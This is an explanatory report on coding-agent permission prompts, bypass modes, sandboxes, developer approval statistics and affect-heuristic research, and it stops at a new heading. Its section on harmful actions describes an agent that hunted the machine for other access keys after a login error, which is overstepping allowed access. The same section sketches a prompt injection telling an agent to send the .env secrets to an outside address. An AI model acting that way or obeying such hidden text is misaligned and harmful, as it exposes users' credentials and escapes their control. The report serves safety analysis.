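# How enthusiasm shapes the risks developers accept from autonomous coding agents

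## Permission prompts and the choice to switch them off

A coding agent is an AI system that writes software, opens and edits files, runs commands and reads the results. Well-known examples are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Amazon's Kiro, and Cursor. A chatbot that only suggests code leaves the developer to copy it, run it and see what it does, while an agent takes those steps itself, on the developer's machine and usually with the developer's access to files, passwords and company servers.

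Coding agents are built to stop before an action that could change something and show a permission prompt, a request for the developer to approve or refuse that one action. Developers can turn the prompts off, and a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start that way, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). One explanation is enthusiasm, since people who like a tool may see less danger in it. But developers might also turn the prompts off because responding takes time, because their attention wears out, because long runs without mishap have made them confident, or because newer safeguards make the prompts seem redundant.

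### One session, three interruptions

In *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro*, Giri and Raina (2026), two engineers who work on Kiro, describe an ordinary case. A developer who asked the agent to fix a failing test would see it pause before running the tests, before editing the source file, and again before rerunning the tests. Each pause made sense on its own, but they added up on a longer task.

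Anthropic's *Configure permissions* reproduces the prompt that Claude Code shows at the first of those stops. The prompt contains a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command itself, `npm test`, and four possible answers. The developer can answer yes, yes without being asked again about commands that begin with `npm test`, yes with later approvals handed to a second AI model, or no. After a yes, the command runs and the agent uses the output to decide what to edit. If the developer answers no and adds a comment, the agent takes the comment as the reason for the refusal and carries on. A no without a comment ends the agent's turn.

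Two of the four answers a developer can give to a permission prompt reduce the number of future prompts. "Don't ask again" expires with the session for a file edit, but for a shell command (one typed to the operating system) it holds permanently in that repository, the folder that contains the project and its history. The prompt also doesn't always show what a command will do. For example, `npm test` runs whatever script the project has defined under that name, so a developer who approves it without seeing the script is mostly relying on what test commands normally do.

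### From approving everything to approving nothing

Approving each action is the most restrictive arrangement. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the agent can read project files and run harmless commands such as `ls`, which lists a folder, but it asks before most edits, other commands and network requests. Anthropic warns that an approved command can write anywhere the user's account can, including outside the project. Toolmakers are also moving away from approving each action as the default. Cursor's *Run Modes* lists May 2026 as the end of "Ask Every Time" for new users, although an empty list of permitted commands has the same effect. According to Anthropic, current versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in a mode where a model approves actions.

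The next step is the allow rule, a saved setting that lets a named kind of command run without a prompt. How much it permits depends on how the developer writes it. Most developers use Git to track changes to code, and the `git log` command displays the history of those changes. A rule for `git log *` therefore permits little beyond viewing that history. A rule for `git *` is shorter and saves more prompts, but Anthropic cautions that it permits every git command, including those that discard work, and even an option that makes git run another program. Rules for programs designed to launch other programs have the same weakness, because they permit any command that follows the launcher, including a deletion.

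A sandbox, by contrast, is an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach and damage, so its protection does not depend on anyone reading a command. Anthropic states that Claude Code's sandbox lets commands write only to the working folder and connect only to approved network addresses. Commands can run without prompts within those limits. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that this cut prompts by 84% in the company's own use. By default, however, sandboxed commands can still read most of the computer and delete the project folder, and the agent's built-in editing tools work outside the sandbox under the ordinary permission system.

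OpenAI's *Sandbox* distinguishes the sandbox, which limits what the agent can touch, from the approval policy, which determines when it must stop and ask. Codex combines the two by default, working freely inside the project and asking before it goes outside. Any single ranking of agents by "freedom" is therefore a little rough, since an agent that never asks but is confined to one folder may be less dangerous than one that asks before every command but gives those commands access to the whole machine.

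Under automated review, a second AI model checks the agent's actions in place of the developer. Claude Code's auto mode, Cursor's Auto-review and Kiro's "Approve for me" all work this way. Some actions still go to a person, and all three companies warn that the review does not catch everything.

The most permissive setting is bypass mode, also called "YOLO mode" or "skipping permissions", which lets the agent act without permission prompts. Developers turn it on with `--dangerously-skip-permissions` in Claude Code, "Run Everything" in Cursor, and `trust-all-tools` in Kiro. In Codex, the flag that removes both the approvals and the sandbox has the official alias `--yolo`, and OpenAI marks it as not recommended. On first use, Claude Code displays a warning and asks the developer to accept responsibility for what follows. It saves the acceptance, so later sessions start without the warning.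 Explicit prohibitions still apply in bypass mode, and a command that would delete the user's home folder still triggers a prompt unless the developer also sets the variable `CLAUDE_CODE_EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS`. Anthropic advises using bypass mode only in isolated environments, such as containers and virtual machines, where the agent cannot harm the host computer.

### How an action goes wrong

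Permission prompts exist because a small share of an agent's actions will be harmful. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026, lists four causes of harmful actions and takes some of its examples from the company's internal incident log.

The first is overeager initiative, in which the agent understands the goal and tries to help but goes past anything the user would have approved. In one logged case, an agent ran into a login error halfway through a task. Instead of asking, it began searching the machine's settings and configuration files for other access keys that might work. This looks resourceful rather than hostile, but the keys may have been there for a different purpose.

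An agent makes an honest mistake when it acts on wrong facts. For example, it might delete a resource that other people are using because it mistook the resource for a test copy. This kind of failure is probably the hardest to catch from a permission prompt, because the command would have been fine if the agent had been right, and the prompt doesn't show that other people are using the resource.

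Prompt injection is an attack in which someone hides instructions in text that an agent reads, to divert it from its user's task. Suppose a file in a downloaded project contains a line saying to send `.env`, where many projects keep passwords and keys, to a certain web address "for validation". An agent that obeys gives the attacker those secrets, even though its user never asked it to send them.

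The fourth cause is a misaligned model, one that pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that it was not seeing this in practice, though it tested each new model for it.

Each protection works better against some of these causes than others. A sandbox that blocks unknown addresses can stop the stolen `.env` from leaving, whether or not anyone noticed the hidden line, but it doesn't help a developer whose agent misjudges which files in the project folder are disposable. A careful human reader might catch that misjudgment but miss the hidden line.

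### Liking a tool, seeing its dangers, and taking the risk

The claim that enthusiasm leads developers to accept more risk connects three concepts. Enthusiasm is positive feeling towards a tool, not the belief that it is useful or reliable. Risk perception is how likely and how bad a person thinks a harm is. Risk acceptance is what the person does when faced with a risk, whatever they say about it.

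Enthusiasm for an agent, perceived risk, and the choice to switch off permission prompts need separate measures because any one can change without the others. Of two developers who use bypass mode, one may love the agent and be unable to imagine it doing damage, while the other finds it irritating and thinks a disaster quite possible, but has a deadline. A count of settings would treat them as the same. A third developer may love the tool and still read every prompt.

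Asking developers about their worries also does not show how closely they review an agent's actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers who use coding agents, found that those who knew of an incident or a worrying practice were more likely than others to often approve actions without close review. Heavy users may simply hear of more incidents and face more prompts, but whatever the reason, knowing about the dangers did not predict closer review.

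In a proper test, researchers would therefore ask people how they feel about the tool, ask them separately to estimate the likelihood and severity of harm, and measure their behaviour from records of what they approved and which mode they used. The records should also describe where the agent ran, because the mode alone doesn't show how much risk a developer accepted. Bypass mode is a fairly cautious choice in a disposable container with no passwords and no access to the company's servers, but a riskier one on a laptop logged in to a live customer database.

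### When skipping the prompts pays

Some of the people who skip prompts may be right to. To tell a mistake from a sensible trade, it helps to write the trade down. Over a fixed period, such as a working day, let

- t be the time the developer spends on prompts, and w the value of that time;
- p be the chance that the agent attempts a dangerous action, and L the loss if it goes through;
- c be the share of dangerous actions that the developer would catch by reading the prompts.

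With prompts on, the developer pays w·t in time and still bears (1 − c)·p·L, the expected loss from dangerous actions that slip past. With prompts off, the time cost disappears and the developer bears the whole of p·L. The difference between the two expected losses is c·p·L, which is all the protection that the prompts provide. Skipping them pays when

**w·t > c·p·L**

Suppose a developer whose time is worth $60 an hour spends ten minutes a day on permission prompts, at a cost of $10. If the chance of a dangerous action is 1 in 1,000 per day and the loss would be $20,000, the expected loss is $20 a day. The prompts are therefore worth keeping only if the developer catches more than 50% of dangerous actions. Catching 80% saves $16 a day, while catching 10% saves $2.

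The result therefore depends heavily on c, the chance that a person refuses a dangerous command, which people are poorly placed to judge in themselves. In an experiment that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers each met one clearly dangerous command among their routine prompts, and only 13.6% refused it. At that rate, the prompts in the invented example are worth about $2.70 a day, and breaking even would take a rate nearly four times as high. But the testers were working in a test environment with nothing of their own at stake, and Anthropic published the result while arguing for its automated alternative, so a developer guarding a real database may well do better.

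The rule only compares keeping the prompts on with switching them off. The inattentive reader in the example faces an expected loss of $18 a day with the prompts on and $20 with them off. Both are bad, and it is better to reduce p or L another way, such as with a sandbox. The rule also doesn't account for who bears each loss. If the developer's time and the employer's database are at stake, skipping the prompts can benefit the developer but not the employer.

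Each proposed cause of skipping the prompts affects a particular term. The table starts with the careful reader, for whom the prompts cost $10 and save $16, and changes one thing at a time. These figures are also invented.

| Proposed cause | What changes | Invented change | Cost of prompts against saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liking the tool | Felt p and felt L fall | Chance feels like 1 in 2,000; felt loss unchanged | $10 against a felt $8 |
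| Felt productivity | w rises | An hour feels worth $120 | $20 against $16 |
| Worn-out attention | c falls | Catches 10%, down from 80% | $10 against $2 |
| A run of safe sessions | Estimated p falls | Estimate drops to 1 in 4,000 | $10 against an estimated $4 |
| Safeguards | Real p or real L falls | Sandbox limits the loss to $5,000 | $10 against $4 |

In every row, the careful reader now has a reason to switch the prompts off, but some reasons are better than others. Skipping the prompts is a sound decision if a sandbox truly limits the loss. It is also sound, in a narrow sense, if the developer is too worn out to read them, because unread prompts give no protection, though the danger is as large as before. Liking the tool changes only how dangerous the developer thinks it is, so switching the prompts off still gives up $16 of protection. A run of safe sessions could be real evidence,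 or it could be too short to mean much. Feeling productive is a good reason only if the hour is worth as much as the developer feels it is.

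## How often developers skip the checks

A developer can skip a check by approving a prompt without reading it, saving a rule that stops the prompt from appearing, or turning off all prompts. Most of the numbers on these habits come from Anthropic, which has usage data from Claude Code. Some are shares of prompts and others are shares of users or sessions, so they can't be compared directly. For example, a tenth of developers can easily account for a quarter of sessions.

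### Nearly every prompt gets a yes

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% it reported in March. The change is hard to interpret because the company did not state the period or the group of users behind either number. Developers may have grown less attentive, or newer models may have proposed fewer commands that users would want to refuse. Saved rules should have lowered the approval rate, since they remove routine commands from the count and leave the prompts that need more thought.

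Careful developers would also have a high approval rate. Suppose 1 prompt in 1,000 is dangerous. Over 10,000 prompts, a developer who catches 80% of dangerous commands refuses eight of them, and a developer who catches 10% refuses one. Their approval rates differ by 0.07 percentage points, which is too small to show in a figure rounded to a whole number. If danger is that rare, nearly all of the 3% that users refuse must be commands that were harmless but unwanted.

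Anthropic grants that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but still takes the 97% as a sign that many people approve them by reflex. It points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval before starting work. But developers who reject a plan are often just asking for a better one. The option in Anthropic's documentation reads "No, keep planning", and developers who pick it tell the agent what to change. A command to run the tests rarely needs such revision. The experiment with 1,053 testers is better evidence of inattention, because testers should always have rejected the planted command.

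### Saved rules and bypass mode

Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands by hand. It also reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have a rule for an interpreter, such as `python:*`. An interpreter rule is nearly as permissive as allowing any shell command, because the agent can write and run a script that does anything the user's account can do.

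Anthropic does not say what the 5% and 43% are percentages of. If they are shares of all active users, 48% have a rule that permits almost anything, and nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote one of this kind. If they are shares of the users who wrote rules, about 24% of active users have one. Either way, the share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. In its March article, Anthropic attributed these blanket rules to convenience.

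The 62% figure is the broadest measure in the set because it counts every user who has used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. Someone who clicked it once for `npm test` in one project counts the same as someone who hasn't seen a prompt in months.

The 25% figure for bypass mode is a share of interactive sessions, so developers who run more sessions count for more. If one of ten developers opens 30 sessions a week, all in bypass mode, and the other nine open ten each with the prompts on, bypass mode accounts for 30 of 120 sessions, or 25%, though only one developer uses it. The figure also covers only the mode in which a session starts, and a developer can change modes partway through.

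Anthropic's 25% figure doesn't separate sessions in disposable containers from those on developers' own laptops. The settings also don't show why developers chose them, and the reason may not be that they like the tool. Anthropic reports that fatigue with the prompts was pushing engineers at one customer, Gusto, towards bypass mode.

### What changes with experience

If enthusiasm or trust grows with use, longtime users should check less than newcomers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compared Claude Code users by the number of sessions they had completed. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

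Interruptions also rose with experience. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users about 9%.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people oversee the agent as they get used to it, though another reading is that they become less careful. A newcomer who approves each action has little need to interrupt, because the next prompt is already a chance to object. An experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when something looks wrong. The company concludes that experienced users aren't necessarily giving up oversight, and it argues against requiring people to approve every action.

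The rise in interruptions only partly supports this. A developer who used to refuse unwanted commands at the prompt may now interrupt them instead, without objecting any more often. The increase is also small compared with the growth in unapproved sessions, and The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Even at the higher rate, about 91% of turns run without an interruption.

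People's reasons for interrupting matter more. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. In the largest group, 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In another 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to go on alone. These are mostly complaints about the quality or pace of the work, and preventing damage is not among the five most common reasons. An interruption may also come too late, since a command that deletes a folder can finish before anyone can stop it.

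Developers can also reasonably intervene less when an agent improves. Among Anthropic staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. A higher success rate does not by itself show that the agent is safer.

Long runs probably get the least supervision. In *AI Agent Autonomy*, Jellyfish, which sells engineering analytics, measured how much of each Claude Code turn had a human actively involved. A human was involved for 30% of the time or less in 9% of the shortest 90% of turns, but in 83% of the longest 0.1%. Part of the gap arises because a minute of typing is half of a two-minute turn but about 1% of a ninety-minute one. Jellyfish also could not distinguish people interrupting the agent from people adding information.

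Another problem with the February study is that users who reached 750 sessions may always have differed from those who stopped early. The study included only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so to reach 750 sessions by the date of publication, a user had to average about five a day, weekends included. Someone who used the tool that often probably liked it from the start or had a job that depended on it.

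Such a difference could produce the whole rise even if nobody changed their habits. Suppose that, of 100 newcomers, 20 always let the agent run without approval and 80 never do. If all 20 stay but only 30 of the cautious 80 do, the share of sessions run without approval rises from 20% to 40%, assuming everyone is equally active. Following the same people from their first session would show how much of the rise came from people changing their habits.

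Anthropic also says that Claude Code asked before acting by default at the time, so part of the rise in auto-approval may just come from users eventually changing that setting. It adds that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

### Settings files on GitHub

UpGuard (2026) had no access to Claude Code's usage data, so in January 2026 it analysed 18,470 `settings.local.json` files from GitHub, a site where developers store and publish code. Each file lists the permissions a developer has granted Claude Code in one project.

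Of these files, 22.2% let the agent delete files with the `rm` command without asking, 14.5% let it run any Python script, and 14.4% let it run any JavaScript script through Node.js. Almost 20% let the agent push code to GitHub, so it could publish a change no one had looked at. The second most common permission, in 29% of files, was for `find`, which is usually used to search for files but has an option that runs any other command on whatever it finds. Only 1.1% of the files contained a deny rule, which forbids an action outright.

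These files are a poor sample of developers, because developers usually tell Git to leave local settings out of a shared project, and the ones in UpGuard's collection had not. They may have been less experienced or less careful than most, or working on hobby projects with little to lose. The collection also contains no private company code, and it probably leaves out developers who answer every prompt by hand, since they have no permissions to save.

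The deny-rule figure is likely too low for another reason. Claude Code also reads settings that apply to a whole machine or organisation, and a developer who keeps deny rules there would appear in UpGuard's data to have none.

UpGuard also wrote that "4,101 users" granted the deletion permission, but it had counted 4,101 files, and one developer with several projects can own several files. The press release, which appeared as CIO Influence's *New Research from UpGuard*, went further, saying that one in five developers grant "unrestricted workstation access". Permission to delete files is dangerous but not unrestricted access. A rule allowing Python comes closer, and about one file in seven had one. UpGuard sells cybersecurity and risk management, so it benefits when such findings sound alarming.

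UpGuard's shares are still lower than Anthropic's, at least if the 43% with interpreter rules are a share of all active users. The gap probably arises partly because Anthropic counts users and UpGuard counts files. A developer with one broad rule and nine cautious projects counts as one case in Anthropic's figure but could add nine clean files to UpGuard's. The rules were also spreading in the months between the two counts.

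### Developers who say they block changes

Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* reports more caution among 1,100 developers and other professionals polled in late April 2026. Sixty percent said they block agents from making unapproved system changes, and 63% said they rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot.

The poll and the product data can both be accurate, mainly because "unapproved" can mean different things. A developer who says yes to every prompt without reading any of them does literally block unapproved changes. Arguably, so does one who approved all Python scripts months ago with a single rule. Developers probably also overstate how careful they are to some extent, since blocking unapproved changes is the respectable answer.

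The difference in units matters here too. Nine of the ten imaginary developers who ran 25% of their combined sessions in bypass mode could truthfully say that they block unapproved changes. Likewise, a developer who says they "rarely" use autopilot could still be among the 62% who have used bypass mode or saved a shell command.

The poll also covered a wider group than Claude Code's users. GitHub Copilot was the respondents' most used coding assistant at 61%, ahead of Claude Code at 51%. The questions were about agents at work, where an employer may do the blocking, and only 59% of respondents used agents there. Stack Overflow doesn't say whether the 60% is a share of those users or of all respondents.

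Even if respondents answered accurately, 40% did not say they block unapproved changes. That is consistent with a product in which a quarter of sessions start in bypass mode.

| Source | Date | Finding | Unit counted | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpGuard | January 2026 | 22.2% allow file deletion, 14.5% any Python script; 1.1% have a deny rule | Published settings files | People don't normally publish these files |
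| Anthropic | February 2026 | Full auto-approval rises from about 20% to over 40% | Sessions, by user's experience | Those who stay may differ from those who leave |
| Anthropic | February 2026 | Interruptions rise from 5% to about 9% | Turns, by user's experience | Most common reasons have little to do with danger |
| Anthropic | March 2026 | 93% approved | Permission prompts | No stated period or user group |
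| Stack Overflow | Late April 2026 | 60% block unapproved changes | Survey respondents | Self-reported, and "unapproved" is vague |
| Anthropic | August 2026 | 97% approved | Permission prompts | Harmless and dangerous commands counted together |
| Anthropic | August 2026 | 25% start in bypass mode | Interactive sessions | Heavy users weigh more; no record of isolation |
| Anthropic | August 2026 | 62% have used bypass mode or "don't ask again" | Users | One saved command counts as much as constant bypass |
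| Anthropic | August 2026 (data from June) | 49.5% have written an allow rule | Active command-line users | Unclear how many of the rules are broad |

### New defaults since August 2026

All of these figures are from before Claude Code's default mode changed. Anthropic introduced auto mode, which automates review, in March as an option on one plan (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026) and opened it to all users in July. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. In late September, version 2.1.283 made it the default on every plan and provider, according to *Claude Code Modes Compared* (Aleinikov, 2026). Anthropic's documentation confirms this for interactive sessions in the terminal and in the VS Code editor.

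Developers who had already chosen another starting mode for their own machine generally keep it, although many get a one-time question about switching. Organisations that use Anthropic's settings for US health-privacy law still start in Manual mode. Scripted runs in current versions also start in Manual mode unless someone sets a different one.

A new approval rate would therefore not be comparable with the 97%. In auto mode, a person sees a prompt mainly when one of their own rules requires it, or when the reviewing model has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Those decisions are harder than whether to run the tests. Most other prompts would come from people who chose to keep approving actions themselves. Refusals could rise considerably even if no developer became more careful.

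Smaller changes affect the other counts. Since 18 August, according to Anthropic's changelog, Claude Code has withheld the "don't ask again" option when it cannot display the whole command, which removes some of the clicks counted in the 62%. Since 26 August, prompts for shell commands have offered "Yes, and switch to auto mode", so a single approval can end most of the prompts for that session. Claude Code also now suspends broad allow rules in auto mode and restores them when the developer leaves it.

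The share of sessions in bypass mode may fall for similar reasons. Some developers used it only to avoid the prompts, and they now have an alternative that requires no action from them. Current versions of Claude Code also ignore a bypass setting stored in a project's files and start the session in Manual mode. A lower share could therefore reflect the new design more than any change in how developers feel about risk.

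A repeat of the February study would be the hardest to compare with the original. At the time, newcomers had to approve most actions unless they chose to turn the prompts off. Most now start without routine prompts, so the 20% starting rate would rise sharply if Anthropic counted automated review as full auto-approval. Before mid-August, a session without prompts usually meant that the developer had changed a setting, whether out of enthusiasm, fatigue or habit, but now the developer may simply have kept the default.

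## How liking a tool lowers the risk people see in it

Records of settings and sessions show what developers permit an agent to do, but not how they feel about it. A developer who likes an agent might see its dangers clearly and accept them for the sake of the benefits, but psychologists have found evidence that liking something makes its dangers look smaller. They call this the affect heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge both the risk and the benefit of a thing by their feelings, or "affect", toward it.

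### Why useful things look safe

In the real world, riskier activities probably tend to be more beneficial. People accept danger only if they gain something from it, so societies usually ban or abandon activities that are both dangerous and useless. A safe activity can survive whether it is very useful or nearly pointless.

People tend to see less benefit in things they consider riskier, according to Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*. They tend to see smoking, alcoholic drinks and food additives as high in risk and low in benefit, and vaccines, antibiotics and X-rays as high in benefit and low in risk.

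*A psychological study of the inverse relationship* (Alhakami and Slovic, 1994) found, using two different measures, that people tended to see less risk in activities they considered more beneficial. It linked this pattern to people's overall opinion of an activity. Those who liked the activity tended to judge its risks low and its benefits high, and those who disliked it did the reverse.

That result could also be explained without feeling. Someone rating the risk of X-rays might subtract the benefits and report what is left, which would give a very beneficial technology a low "risk" score. Finucane and colleagues ran two experiments to see whether feeling played a part.

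### Ratings against the clock

Consulting a feeling is much faster than weighing pros and cons. If feelings produce the link between low risk and high benefit, hurrying people should strengthen it.

Finucane and colleagues asked 54 first-year psychology students in Western Australia to rate the risks and benefits of 23 activities and technologies, such as cars, pesticides and mobile phones. The students rated risk and benefit in separate rounds, both on a seven-point scale. The researchers randomly assigned 28 students to work under time pressure. For each rating, these students saw an on-screen clock run down in 5.2 seconds, and then the computer beeped until they answered. The other 26 had no time limit.

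The researchers measured the link with a correlation, which runs from −1 (one score always falls as the other rises) through 0 (no relation) to +1. Within each person's ratings, the correlation averaged −0.45 under time pressure and −0.33 without it. The researchers also calculated a correlation across people for each item. These correlations averaged −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it, and they were more negative under time pressure for 19 of the 23 items. For alcoholic drinks, the correlation was 0.07 without time pressure and −0.71 with it.

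The difference between −0.45 and −0.33 fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, even on a test that counted only differences in the expected direction. On a test that allowed for either direction, a gap that large would occur by chance about 11% of the time if time pressure had no effect. For mobile phones, arguably the item most like a software tool, the figure moved slightly in the opposite direction from the one expected, from −0.44 without time pressure to −0.36 with it. One item in a sample this small proves little, but the evidence that haste matters is weak.

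### Good news about one thing only

The other experiment changed what people knew. University of Oregon students rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. They then read a short text about each technology and rated it again. Each student's texts covered only one side: high risk, low risk, high benefit or low benefit. (The paper gives the number of students as 213 in one place, but its results cover 219.)

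If people judge risk and benefit separately, a text about safety shouldn't change their benefit ratings. If they judge both by an overall feeling, the text should improve that feeling and raise the benefit ratings too. The low-risk text on nuclear power described its safety record, its federal regulators and plants built to resist accidents, but didn't mention any benefits. It lowered the average risk rating from 7.48 to 6.61 and raised the average benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02.

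Across the twelve combinations of text and technology, the average shifts in the two ratings had a correlation of −0.75, but individuals were much less consistent. The texts moved the rating they were meant to move in only half of the 657 trials. In those trials, the other rating moved as predicted 45% of the time, did not change in 31% of cases and moved opposite to the prediction in 23%.

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated this experiment with 1,552 people, half from the United States and half from the United Kingdom. The correlations across group averages were as strong as before, at −0.87 and −0.84. The average changes on the ten-point scales were less even:

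| Subject of the text | Rating the text didn't mention | Predicted change | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | Benefit | Down | −1.01 |
| Low risk | Benefit | Up | +0.74 |
| High benefit | Risk | Down | −0.62 |
| Low benefit | Risk | Up | −0.14 |

Three of the four predictions held, but telling people that a technology was less useful than they had thought did not make it seem more dangerous to them. The original experiment had shown the same weakness. Only two of its twelve results broke the pattern, and both came from texts that described a technology's benefits as low.

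Efendic and colleagues also point out that neither their replication nor the original study showed that one rating affects the other through feeling. Some people may just take "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good". The link was somewhat stronger among American participants who reported a more pleasant mood, which fits an explanation based on feeling, but the researchers only measured mood and did not change it.

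Some participants may also have reasoned sensibly. According to the high-benefit text, nuclear power reduces dependence on oil imports from distant countries. The original benefit question covered American society as a whole, and the risk question was similar. A reader could reasonably count a steadier energy supply as a reduction in risk.

There is good evidence that hearing about benefits lowers people's risk ratings, but less evidence that liking is the reason. Nobody in the replication was under time pressure, so the evidence about its effect still comes only from the 54 students.

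### From nuclear power to a coding agent

Suppose a developer asks an agent to move a project to a new version of its main library. She expects the job to take her a day, but the agent finishes it in an hour and the tests pass. She is delighted. Then the agent asks to run a script she doesn't recognise, and she wonders whether to switch to bypass mode for the rest of the afternoon.

To decide properly, she would need to know how likely the agent is to do something dangerous and how much damage would follow. She knows neither, and finding out would mean reading the script and checking what it can reach. She already knows how she feels about the agent, and if she takes the shortcut, she judges the danger by that feeling. Because she feels very good about it, the danger now seems smaller than it did that morning, although the past hour has mostly shown her that the agent is fast.

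If the affect heuristic applies to coding agents, developers who like an agent more should rate harm from it as less likely or less severe than other developers who use the same agent with the same access. Good news about the agent's speed should be enough to lower their ratings of danger. This may happen even when the news is false, and developers can overestimate how much time these tools save them.

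Haste should make both effects stronger, but this prediction has the weakest support and is hard to check from behaviour. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), one developer said that with three hours to deliver something, he was not going to read anything. He may have thought the agent was as dangerous as ever. A deadline leaves less time for reading prompts, so a rushed approval doesn't show that a developer sees less risk. Researchers would have to ask hurried developers to rate the risk.

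The replication also suggests, more speculatively, that an agent could come to seem less dangerous over months of use, even if good and bad sessions were equally common. If news of high benefit lowers perceived risk but news of low benefit doesn't raise it, an impressive session would make the agent seem safer and a disappointing one wouldn't reverse the change. But participants in these experiments read one text per technology and answered immediately, so it isn't clear that the changes last or add up.

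The effect was also modest. A drop of 0.62 points is about 7% of the range of a ten-point scale. The careful reader in the earlier invented example faces an expected loss of $20 a day without prompts, and she would have a reason to switch them off only if that loss felt like less than $12.50. There is no reliable way to convert points on a rating scale into dollars, but if the effect on developers is about as modest as the effect on readers of those texts, it would mostly sway people who were already close to switching the prompts off.

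### When a capable agent really is safer

A developer who relaxes after an agent has worked brilliantly for an hour can reasonably defend her reaction. An agent that writes better code may well make fewer mistakes, whereas nuclear power doesn't become safer by producing more electricity. The agent's competence could therefore make it both more useful and less dangerous. If so, seeing that it is useful should lower her estimate of the danger, regardless of how she feels about it.

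A small calculation shows how far this reasoning can go. Suppose half of all agents are strong and half are weak, and she doesn't know which kind she has. A strong agent finishes a day's work in an hour 60% of the time, and a weak one does so 20% of the time. After one such success, the chance that hers is strong is

**(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.75**

Suppose also that a strong agent attempts a dangerous action on 1 day in 2,000 and a weak one on 3 days in 2,000. Before the success, her estimate should have been 1 in 1,000. Afterwards it should be

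**0.75 × 1/2,000 + 0.25 × 3/2,000 = 0.00075, or about 1 in 1,333**

For the careful reader, this lowers the value of the prompts from $16 to $12, so they are still worth the $10 a day they cost her. If she is so pleased that the chance feels like 1 in 2,000, the prompts seem to save only $8, and she switches them off. Sound inference accounts for the drop from $16 to $12. The further drop to $8 is a halo effect, in which a good overall impression shifts a particular judgment further than the evidence supports.

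The competence argument is also stronger for some dangers than for others. A better agent should make fewer honest mistakes, such as deleting a live resource because it looked like a test copy. But it may be no less prone to overeager initiative, since the skill that gets it around other obstacles may also help it get around a login error by using someone else's access key. Its speed is very weak evidence of whether it would obey instructions hidden in a file. A capable agent also takes more actions in a day, so its daily risk can rise even as the risk of each action falls.

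A developer who comes to think an accident is less likely after an hour of fast work with an agent may have learned something about the agent. But the damage an accident would do depends mainly on what the agent can reach and whether there are backups, and the hour's work changes neither. If she also comes to think an accident would do less damage, a better explanation is that she likes the agent.

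### What developers say about trust

Developers often name competence when they explain what would make them relax. *From Delegation to Action Approval* asked what would lead them to give an agent more autonomy, and 66% of the answers mentioned reliability, which included getting the work right, checking its own work, fitting changes to the project and remembering its context. This supports the competence argument, although people don't always know what influences them, and an agent can do its assigned task correctly while doing damage elsewhere. Respondents also asked for limits on the agent, a clearer view of its actions or a way to undo them in 59% of the answers. A developer who overlooked the danger out of enthusiasm would have less reason to ask for any of these.

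Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, most of whom answered questions about permissions. Of those who did, 57.0% said they were more likely to grant a permission if they trusted the tool or its vendor from experience or reputation. This answer combines experience with reputation, which the competence argument would keep separate. Experience with an agent is evidence about that agent, while a vendor's reputation may reflect a good safety record or just admiration for the brand. Another 31.8% said they watched the agent less closely after it had performed reliably several times, which is closer to learning from evidence.

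The practitioners also distinguished between actions. Almost all (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions, and 69.2% were less willing to let an agent delete files. But a halo effect could still make every action seem safer than it is, even if deleting files still seemed riskier than reading them. One interviewee explicitly separated his trust in the tool from its performance, saying he trusted it, "but that doesn't mean it does what it claims to".

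Larger surveys show feeling, trust and the use of agents going together, with an important exception. *How Developers Actually Use AI Coding Tools* (2026), a data analysis on a developer's personal site, sorted 30,816 respondents to Stack Overflow's 2025 survey into three groups:

| Share of respondents | Typical feeling about AI | Typical trust in its accuracy | Typical use of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
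| 36.9% | Very favourable | Some trust | Daily |
| 37.3% | Favourable | Some distrust | None, and no plans to start |
| 25.7% | Very unfavourable | High distrust | None, and no plans to start |

The developers in the middle row also use AI tools every day and view them favourably, but they distrust the output and don't use agents. Liking the tools was evidently not enough to make them delegate work to agents. The difference could come from trust, or from having a "favourable" rather than a "very favourable" view, and the table can't separate the two.

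The groups are also rather loose. The method places people together because they gave similar answers to questions about feeling, trust and use, so some of the similarity within each group comes from the method. The groups scored 0.22 on a measure of separation where 1 would mean perfectly distinct. The same analysis grouped 7,041 respondents to a survey by JetBrains, which makes programming tools, and those groups scored 0.05. The most active JetBrains group had the largest share of people who felt excited about AI and was also the most ready to try agents. But developers who use an agent don't necessarily let it act without approval. It is also unclear whether developers use agents because they like them or like them because they have found them useful.

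### Competence and warmth in an AI adviser

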